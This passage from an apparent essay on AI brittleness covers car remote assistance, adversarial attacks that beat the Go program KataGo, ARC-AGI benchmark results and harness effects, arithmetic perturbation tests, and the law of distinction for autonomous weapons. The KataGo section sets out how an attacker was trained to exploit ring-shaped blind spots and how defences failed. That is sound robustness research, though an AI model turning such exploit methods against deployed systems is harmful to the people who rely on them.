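which is a chance of about 7.5%. If illegally passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should move only when the chance is below about 1%. It should therefore keep waiting, even though the assistant is almost always right. A second "No" from someone else would lower the chance to about 0.2%, provided that the two people don't make the same mistake because they are looking at the same blurred picture. A simpler rule would be to wait until the stop arm has folded in, whatever anyone says. The odds in Austin are unknown, but a single "No" was enough to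 send the car past the bus.

Unusual events can also make many cars request help at once. Suppose that 1,000 cars each send a question every 100 minutes and that an assistant takes 30 seconds to answer. On average, five assistants are busy at any time. If a power cut makes every car send a question every five minutes, the company needs 100 assistants. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation first. The company said afterwards that the surge of requests had delayed its replies and added to the congestion.

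When neither the software nor an assistant can reliably handle a situation, the company can keep its cars out of it. Waymo did this when it tightened its weather limits and stopped using freeways. The Austin school district similarly asked Waymo to suspend service during the hours when students travel by bus, and repeated the request in January 2026 after the violations had continued. A car can follow such a restriction with only a clock and a map, without understanding school buses. But the restriction can't protect against a danger that nobody has foreseen.

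## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple strategy

The hospitals, battlefields and roads in the earlier cases differed from what the systems had been trained or built for. Such differences can't explain a Go program's failures, because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and the program can practise exactly the game it will later play.

Go programs have also been stronger than people for years. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and *Beyond the Board* (2024) describes KataGo, an open-source program, as even more powerful. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that ordinary amateurs can beat, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo.

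### Groups, liberties and capture

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points beside the group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and two adjacent stones have six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

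Players call a group alive if the opponent can't capture it even with the best moves, and dead if its owner can't save it. Much of the skill in Go is seeing early which groups are alive, since whether a large group survives can decide the game.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible next move, and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program then searches ahead, adding one position at a time to a tree of possible continuations. On its own turns in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

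v + α × p × √N / (1 + n)

where v is the average estimate for the positions already examined after that move, p is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of positions examined so far from this point, n is the number examined after this move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that look good, and the second favours moves that the search has neglected.

Suppose α is 1 and the search has examined 1,600 positions, of which 1,500 follow move A. The network gives A a probability of 60%, and its v is 0.99, so A's total is 0.99 + 0.6 × 40/1,501 ≈ 1.006. Move B has a probability of 0.1%, one examined position and a v of 0.98, so its total is 0.98 + 0.001 × 40/2 = 1.00. The search continues with A. If B is the only move that saves a large group, KataGo will keep examining A instead until it searches deep enough to reach the group's capture and A's v drops.

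Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines for each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked plays at the level of a weak professional without any search, and better than any human with more than about 128 visits.

Wu, who created KataGo, explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) that the program learns only from games against itself. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the moves the search preferred, and its estimates of each game's result closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides a better search, which supplies better examples for the next round of training.

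### Training an opponent to beat one program

Wang and colleagues changed this procedure in two ways. Their program played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its internal parameters.

The new program started with random moves, so it would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength and learned little. The researchers therefore first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as their program started to win. Towards the end they also increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits.

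Their first successful program won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which let the program end the game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% at that point, but under the scoring rules it got no points for areas where the opponent still had a few stray stones. The researchers then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves. This stopped the trick completely but created another weakness, because KataGo could no longer pass in stand-offs where whichever player moves first loses stones.

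When the researchers repeated the training against the protected version, they got a program with a different strategy, which also worked without the protection:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversarial program |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but more search clearly helps KataGo. Searching that much is not a practical defence, because 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on expensive home computers. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

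### The ring of stones

The winning strategy is to get KataGo to build a connected ring of stones and then capture it. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo led within ten moves. At move 20 the adversarial program began a small square of stones that looked dead, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74 the adversarial program gradually built a wall round KataGo's ring. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time before move 189, and the researchers thought even someone who had played for a few months might have found it.

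In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move before it. Like the confidence of the Air Force's missile detector, this estimate is not a useful warning of failure.

To check that the ring itself was the problem, the researchers compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The ring was complete in one position and broken in the other, but the best moves, the liberties and the safety of every group were the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The difference showed up most clearly in a few parts of the network's 26th layer, and training on ring positions changed the same parts.

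David Wu suggested that the network had learned a local method of judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on larger groups. For example, a local method could fail on a ring if each stone added its own liberties to a running total and passed it to the next stone. In a chain with two ends, the count would stop at the last stone, but in a ring it would return to the first. A second trip would count every liberty again, so a ring with three liberties would seem to have six. Nobody has shown that KataGo's network counts this way.

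### Other programs and human players

The adversarial program had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

People can use the strategy more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional win almost every game. Other players have since repeated the attack on several programs.

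The adversarial program is poor at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on the public server it had a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to novices. This shows that it found a specific weakness in KataGo, because a program that was better than KataGo overall would have beaten the novices too.

### Why playing against itself left the gap

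KataGo trains mostly on positions from games against itself, and large rings are normally very rare in good play. The network Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games. If a ring had decided one game in a million, the training data would have included about 57 such games, and mistakes on them would have added almost nothing to the average error the network was trained to reduce.

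Rarity may not be the whole explanation. KataGo loses a game by misjudging a ring only if the opponent surrounds and captures the ring. In self-play the opponent uses the same network, which also rates the ring as safe, so it is unlikely to spend dozens of moves surrounding it. The ring then survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm the mistaken estimate.

In theory, an idealised form of self-play removes such weaknesses because it leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play explores only a tiny part of the game, and it can fail when strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Some researchers had expected such circles to be less common among strong players, so the one Wang and colleagues found is more surprising.

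KataGo may have lost an accidental protection as it became stronger. An earlier version of the adversarial program, which attacked large groups in a similar way, became less successful against a very early KataGo network while improving against later ones. Wang and colleagues think the early network, like a human beginner, made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the group.

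### Average-case and worst-case performance

KataGo's strength is an average over the opponents it usually meets. Like the average test scores discussed earlier, it can hide near-total failure on rare cases. A program's worst-case performance is its win rate against the kind of opponent it does worst against.

Suppose one opponent in 10,000 uses the ring strategy, and KataGo wins 3% of games against such opponents and 99.9% against everyone else. Its average win rate is about 99.89%, while its worst case is 3%. If the strategy becomes popular and one opponent in ten uses it, the average falls to about 90%, even though the program hasn't changed. A high average is therefore reliable only if opponents don't choose their strategy to exploit the program's weakness.

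Wang and colleagues could show only that the worst case is at least this bad, since there may be more effective attacks that nobody has found.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness with adversarial training, which adds examples of the attack to the training data. In December 2022 they began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original adversarial program won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after the adversarial program was trained further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

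Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. They trained new attackers against each, usually starting from an earlier one. Some of the results were:

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, network of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
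| More example positions, network of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker, ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Ring with many exposed stones | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which did not involve rings, KataGo needlessly let its opponent capture two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid a move that recreates an earlier position. This is odd because KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network receives a marker for each move the rule forbids.

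After the researchers reported the two attacks on the December network, KataGo's developer added positions from both to its training. By May 2024, the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack no longer won at all. The researchers then trained another attacker, which used a larger ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Training it, including the earlier attackers it was built on, took about 9% of the computing used to train KataGo.

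Next, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every attacker it had trained against, but the ninth attacker, which it had not trained against, still won 42% of games with 65,536 visits. The attackers differed in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person would hardly notice these differences, but what KataGo learned from one attacker did not reliably carry over to the next.

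This defence also weakened the network's play. With 4,096 visits each, the original unprotected network won 66% of games against the final protected one. The defence did give some protection, because the attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, which limited the number of rounds the researchers could run.

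KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. If this was why it misjudged rings, a vision transformer might do better, because it can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers trained one from scratch through self-play and estimated that it reached the level of top human players. It lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it, and 2.5% to the original attacker, which had never played against a vision transformer. The weakness can therefore occur without a convolutional network. Self-play remains a likely cause, though the researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

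A commenter in the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that training could fix or a huge number. The results suggest something in between. Most of the reliable attacks used rings, so there may be one main fault, but training on particular rings did not remove it. The passing trick and the gift attack exploited other faults.

Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. Another possibility is to train against varied opponents, some of which might try to surround a ring that KataGo's own network rates as safe.

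It is unclear whether KataGo still has the weakness. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, when KataGo's developers were starting to release larger networks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the win rate of over 97%, but that figure is for a network from 2022.

### From Go to other systems

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It is much better than people at its task, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and its training consists of playing against an opponent. If such a program has a serious weakness, they argue, many other systems probably do too. They also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, for example because one misjudged group can lose an otherwise won game, whereas a single error matters less in many other tasks.

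How the weakness was found also limits the comparison. Training the attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days, or six years, of computing on a single graphics processor, though the researchers used many at once to shorten the wait. The attacker played about a million games against copies of KataGo that did not learn from them. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness. An ordinary player was very unlikely to find it by accident, but a car can encounter a flooded road on any wet day.

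The Go results are therefore most relevant where someone gains from making a system fail, as in fraud detection or war. The Marines who evaded a detector with a cardboard box needed far less effort than Wang and colleagues did. A weakness also has to be found only once. Pelrine learned the attack from the game records alone, and it worked on programs whose networks he had never examined. Keeping a system's network secret may not protect it if a similar one is public.

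For systems without opponents, Go supports the narrower conclusion that very high average performance, even under fixed rules, does not show that a program has learned a concept as basic as whether a group of stones is safe. How much this matters depends on how often a missing concept causes failures in ordinary use.

### Human blind spots

Human experts have weaknesses too, and opponents study their games to find them. Nobody can play a million games against a human champion while keeping her from learning, so it is unknown how she would do against an attacker trained this way. These experiments therefore don't show that people have no comparable blind spots.

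People often reply that a person would correct such a mistake after a game or two. This is plausible, though neither research team measured it. Wang and colleagues point out that people adjust their strategy between games against a bot, while the bot stays the same. A champion who lost a large ring would probably review the game and watch for rings in the next one.

Tseng and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on learning between games. They call a program human-robust if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently do substantially better. KataGo fails even when that person is an amateur, because an amateur can beat the ring attacks in the study by capturing the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. The test somewhat favors people, because an all-knowing observer chooses when they take over, whereas a person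 playing the whole game would have to notice the danger unprompted.

The researchers also suggest letting a program keep learning while opponents try to exploit it. This could reduce the time needed to counter an attack, which took KataGo's developers months the first time. But humans don't just adapt faster, they also generalize better. Someone who knows how to defend against one of these rings can almost certainly defend against the others, whereas KataGo lost to new ones after training on many examples.

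## Puzzles designed to be new to the solver

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the French software engineer François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence instead by how efficiently a system learns new skills. By that definition, someone who reached KataGo's strength after 50,000 games, rather than about 57 million, would be far more intelligent than KataGo, though equally skilled.

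Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, a system's result on one task is

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that the training examples don't supply. Prior knowledge is the share the system had at the start, and experience is the share it could have learned from the examples. Suppose two systems with prior knowledge of 0.1 each reach full skill (1) on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. One needs experience of 0.1, so its result is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The other needs 0.4, so its result is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. If the training examples cover everything in the test, the difficulty is zero and so is the result, however skilled the system is.

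*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that this efficiency is all people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. Even this narrower claim makes the idea relevant to brittleness, because a system that picks up skills quickly might cope with a situation it wasn't trained for.

### One puzzle and three possible rules

Nobody can calculate Chollet's quantities for a real system, because they depend on the shortest program that would solve the task. He therefore proposed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares, a "before" and an "after". One rule turns every "before" into its "after", and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, and finding it requires only knowledge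 that nearly everyone has from childhood, such as what an object is and how to count.

A puzzle in this style might have green lines on a black background. In the first pair, green squares surround a single black square, which turns yellow. The simplest rule is that a black square turns yellow if it has green on all four sides. In the second pair, a larger green loop encloses a three-by-three block of black squares. All nine turn yellow, although the middle one touches no green.

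Perhaps a square turns yellow if there is green somewhere above it, below it and on both sides. In the third pair, the larger loop is missing the green square in the middle of its right side, and nothing turns yellow. Six of the nine squares inside still have green in all four directions, so this rule is wrong too. In every pair, a black square turns yellow if every path from it to the edge of the grid crosses green.

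Most people would see that the closed shapes get filled in. An ordinary image classifier would need many more examples than the puzzle's three to learn this one rule.

### From still grids to games without instructions

The original collection, now called ARC-AGI-1, was vulnerable to programs that generated huge numbers of candidate rules and kept any that reproduced all the pairs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-2, which followed in 2025, as a version revised to be harder for systems that had beaten the first by using more computing. Its puzzles often combine several rules, or make one depend on another. In the example above, the closed shapes might turn yellow only if the grid also contains a red square. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two tries.

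ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with games. According to *Sensi* (2026), the player sees a picture of up to 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and has a few actions, one of which restarts the game. Nobody explains what the other actions do or how to win. A player might press one key and see a block move up, then find that another key works only next to a wall, and learn the goal of the level only when they finish it. Later levels add new objects and constraints, so the player has to reuse some of what they learned and revise the rest.

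The score depends on how many actions a player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, uses actions to stand for several costs at once, including time, data and risk. At the launch, the score for a completed level was

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

so a model that took 20 actions where a person took 10 got 25%, and one that took 100 got 1%. Thinking between actions was free. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize has since used the median player among those who finished the level. By the account in *VISTA* (2026), a model can now also earn up to 115% on a level by using fewer actions than the human baseline, although unfinished levels limit its score for the whole game.

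### Scores from May 2025 to November 2026

ARC Prize (2026) said when it launched the games that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. The human figure means that people collectively solved every game, and individuals score much lower. OpenAI, whose models had scored badly, estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would get 48% on the public games.

The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* and its separate analyses. The launch score for the games comes from The Decoder's report and is the best tested model's score, so it is slightly above ARC Prize's 0.26%. The ARC-AGI-3 scores here come from "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize does not publish and which are harder than the public ones.

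| Date | Solver | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-2** | | | |
| 2025 | People | At least two solved each puzzle | – |
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – |
| 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% | $0.20 a puzzle |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.1% | $2.74 a puzzle |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |
| **ARC-AGI-3** | | | |
| Before launch | People | Solved every game | About $13 a game, plus bonuses |
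| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | About $10,000 in all |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 in all |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 in all |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | – |

Other companies quickly caught up with Astra. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.09% on the games and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.72%. The list gives one score per model, and Astra's is 99.95%, which suggests that the November scores also come from the Provider Adapter.

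People were still much cheaper. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 of them public, so the semi-private set contains at most 110. Astra's cheaper run in the table therefore cost at least $170 a game.

### What the surrounding software contributed

A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

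OpenAI changed both settings so that the system kept its private reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long record instead of deleting its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize now tests models under two conditions. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, and works the same way for every company's models. The Provider Adapter adds memory features designed by the model's developer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much memory matters. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* took this as evidence that the software outperformed the reasoning.

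In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and only 17.5% with a little reasoning. This also fits the explanation that the harness was discarding useful work. A model that doesn't reason privately may put more of its thinking in the notes, which are kept for the next move, though ARC Prize did not test this.

The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and a human tester also remembers what she was planning a minute ago. Restoring a model's memory therefore looks more like removing a handicap than giving away answers. Chollet made a similar distinction in comments quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the test but accepted general settings that every customer can use. In an earlier test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 used a harness made by hand for one game and scored 97.1% on that game, then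 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The improvement between models also can't be due to the software. In ARC Prize's official tests without the adapter, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. With both memory features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private ones. The most widely shared comparison, 99.9% against 7.8%, exaggerated the gain because it mixed the two conditions.

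### Practice on the same kind of puzzle

Keeping the test games secret stops a model from memorising them, but developers can still make thousands of similar games to train on. A test game would then be a familiar type of game with new details, and Chollet's measure would give less credit for solving it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises this worry about the whole series, which may measure only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

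The scores on the different versions give the worry some support. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on the games. As late as November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the grids and 2.55% on the games. A model can evidently be good at inferring rules from still pictures and do badly at the games, although the games also require memory and exploration.

Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Witness, provided a more direct check. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compared his results with the official ones. Opus 5 had nearly quadrupled the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, but it scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with two other models. On a game with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. On another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the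 older Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from this genre, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result might be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did improve across Witness, though much less than on the official games. Both observations are compatible with targeted practice that also produced some general ability.

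The records of Astra's play are better evidence of adaptation. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation, tracked objects and planned sequences of moves. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even on games the models solved. It now says this was wrong for frontier models.

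Astra has also done well on new problems that look nothing like games. The physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues collected 50 research problems with unpublished solutions, each of which would take a leading researcher about a day. Astra solved 49, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). The first marking gave it close to 90%, but a review found subtle errors in some of the human answers. The model reportedly had web access and other tools. Its training may well have included similar methods, but it can't have memorised these answers.

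Targeted practice probably explains part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, and a better harness certainly explains part. The physics results and the records of play strongly suggest that something else improved too. The developers have not published what they trained their models on, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

### Familiar arithmetic with small changes

Researchers can also test for brittleness by taking problems a model solves easily and changing details that should make no difference. In the best-known attempt, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school arithmetic problems from a public collection into templates with slots for the names and numbers. Filling the slots in each template in 50 ways gave 5,000 new problems that could be solved by the same steps as the originals. The 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, and the researchers suggested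 that the models were not really reasoning.

Adding one clause that didn't change the answer reduced accuracy more, by up to 65%. Suppose a baker makes 40 rolls in the morning and 30 in the afternoon, five of them smaller than usual, and the question is how many rolls she made. A model that subtracts the five has probably followed a pattern from problems in which every number matters.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original models on problems with changed names and numbers. Only eight showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. With 100 original problems, a model that gets 80% right has a margin of error of about eight points, so a drop of three or four can easily be luck. The new problems also used larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder even for a model that reasons correctly. Adjusting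 for this removed the effect in half of the eight models. The study weakens the broad claim of 2024, but it didn't test problems with added clauses, and the models were old by 2026.

Later work suggests that capable models have largely overcome the problem with wording. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. The stronger models mostly handled changes of format and phrasing, but they did badly on questions with impossible premises, such as how many eggs are left in a box of 12 after someone takes out 15. The right response is to reject the question rather than calculate an answer.

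Letting a model calculate with code doesn't solve this. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a model was less robust on altered problems when it wrote programs to answer them than when it reasoned in words. If the model misreads the problem, running its program correctly still produces a wrong answer.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, the broadest recent test, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently 18 models of 2026 answer easy questions, such as the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They wrote 544 questions in families of four close variants and put each question to the models repeatedly. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When a family counted only if every try at every variant was right, their average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped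 much less with perception than with text.

These percentages don't apply to everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed. They do show that models that solve unpublished physics problems still occasionally fail easy questions. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress within six months, so the remaining gap may also close. Other researchers have altered moral and medical dilemmas in much the same way, though with dilemmas it is often harder to say which changes should matter.

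### Broader training as a remedy

The best models can now work out the rules of a game they have never seen and then play it with fewer actions than most people who finish it. They no longer fit Chollet's 2024 statement that language models work well on known problems "until you introduce any amount of novelty" (quoted in The Decoder's *1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*). Cummings's claim that machine learning fundamentally lacks top-down reasoning is also hard to maintain in that form, since Astra used rules it had inferred to predict the effects of its next moves.

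Astra's results do not settle whether it is intelligent in Chollet's sense. His formula divides by all prior knowledge and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions within the game, not what the model learned in training. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim it is artificial general intelligence. It points out that the games are narrow in scope and format, with fixed rules and a definite end.

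A model can now sometimes adapt while it is being used, which may make it less brittle. The military image models needed retraining on new labelled pictures when they were used in snow. A model that infers rules as it goes might need only a description of what has changed. But broad training is not enough by itself, since several general-purpose models from late 2026 still score below 6% on the games. The games also let a player experiment and restart after a mistake, which a car entering an unfamiliar construction zone can't safely do.

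ARC-AGI-3 does not tell the player the goal, but its designers have set one, and the player advances to the next level on reaching it. The physics problems also have answers that others can check. Raju does not plan another set, because the contributors had already supplied the hardest well-defined problems they could. A model can still explore open research questions, but he does not regard that as a test.

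Checkable answers also make training easier, because a program can score millions of attempts and reward the good ones. This training can teach a model to discover a goal someone has set. It helps much less with judgement, where part of the task is deciding what matters. For example, there is no answer key for whether a patient with a 10% chance of a tumour should have a biopsy.

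## Telling combatants from civilians

Treaties set out whom an army may attack, so the decision to shoot someone in a war, unlike the biopsy decision, has something close to an answer key. But the answer depends on what that person is doing and why, which a camera often can't show. The law also permits some killings that hardly anyone would think right.

The problem of telling combatants from civilians is most pressing for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input after someone switches them on. These weapons include missile defences that navies have used for decades and drones that seek out and attack people.

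### What the law requires

The main legal text is the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires armies to tell civilians from combatants at all times and to direct operations only against military objectives. The protocol defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to a category of combatant. An attacker who is in doubt must treat the person as a civilian.

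This presumption matters most where fighters are rare, because most of the people a classifier flags may then be civilians, just as most positive tests for a rare disease can be false. If 20 of 1,000 men in a market are fighters, a classifier that recognises 95% of fighters and mistakes 5% of civilians for fighters will flag 19 fighters and 49 civilians. The protocol does not set a percentage of certainty above which the presumption stops applying.

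Civilians are safe from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explained this phrase in its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009). An act counts as direct participation only if it meets three criteria:

- **Harm:** the act is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things the law protects.
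- **Direct causation:** the act causes the harm directly, or is an integral part of a specific joint operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the purpose of the act is to support one side in the conflict and hurt another.

Planting a roadside bomb meets all three tests. Assembling the same bomb in a workshop fails the test of direct causation, and robbing a bank for personal gain has no belligerent nexus. People who fight regularly for an armed group lose their protection for as long as they keep that role. The guidance is influential but not binding, and some governments reject parts of it.

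Combatants can also gain protection. Article 41 forbids attacking an enemy who is a prisoner, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is too wounded or sick to defend himself, provided he neither fights nor tries to escape. The rule covers anyone who "should be recognized" as being in this position, so an attacker isn't excused for failing to check.

Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify the target and to limit civilian harm. The law therefore allows some attacks that the attacker knows will kill civilians, but it does not specify how many deaths a given military advantage can justify.

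### The uniformed soldier

A camera can show a man's uniform, insignia and rifle, which usually settle his status in a war between regular armies. Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that machines can already recognise combat dress. A soldier's enemies may attack him even when he is not threatening anyone, such as when he is eating, sleeping or retreating.

A system still has to infer some things. The law protects medics and chaplains even though they wear uniforms, and a medic's armband may be on the side facing away from the camera. A soldier lying still is a lawful target if he is asleep, but not if he is unconscious from a wound.

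The law permits killing an enemy soldier but does not require it. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described an enemy who ran along the top of a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot because he saw him as a fellow creature. A program could correctly classify the man as a combatant and still lack any basis for holding fire.

### The farmer with a rifle

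A camera might show a man in ordinary clothes, in a field, with a rifle. Civilians in many war zones carry guns to protect their families and animals, so the rifle is weak evidence that he is a combatant. Wood says soldiers in doubt should hold fire until the man does something hostile. A machine following the same rule would have to recognise whether he is armed and where he is pointing the weapon, and Wood thinks image recognition can often do both.

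The rule would protect most farmers, but under the ICRC's guidance even firing a gun is not always direct participation. A farmer who shoots at soldiers to defend his family from an unlawful attack is not participating directly in hostilities. To recognise this, the system would need to know who attacked whom, and why. It could also mistake a fighter for a civilian, because a regular fighter for an armed group remains a lawful target even while he hoes his field with his rifle at home.

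The law does not specify how long soldiers should wait before they fire. Waiting gives an innocent farmer time to walk on, but it also increases the risk that a fighter will shoot first. How much danger soldiers should accept to spare a man who is probably a civilian is a moral question.

### The fighter trying to surrender

A camera can show raised hands, a dropped rifle or a white flag. The law requires a clear expression of intent to surrender, so, as Wood points out, the attacker doesn't have to work out what the person is thinking. He says some autonomous platforms already recognise gestures of surrender. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) was a little more cautious, placing basic signs of surrender among recognition problems that range from easy to difficult.

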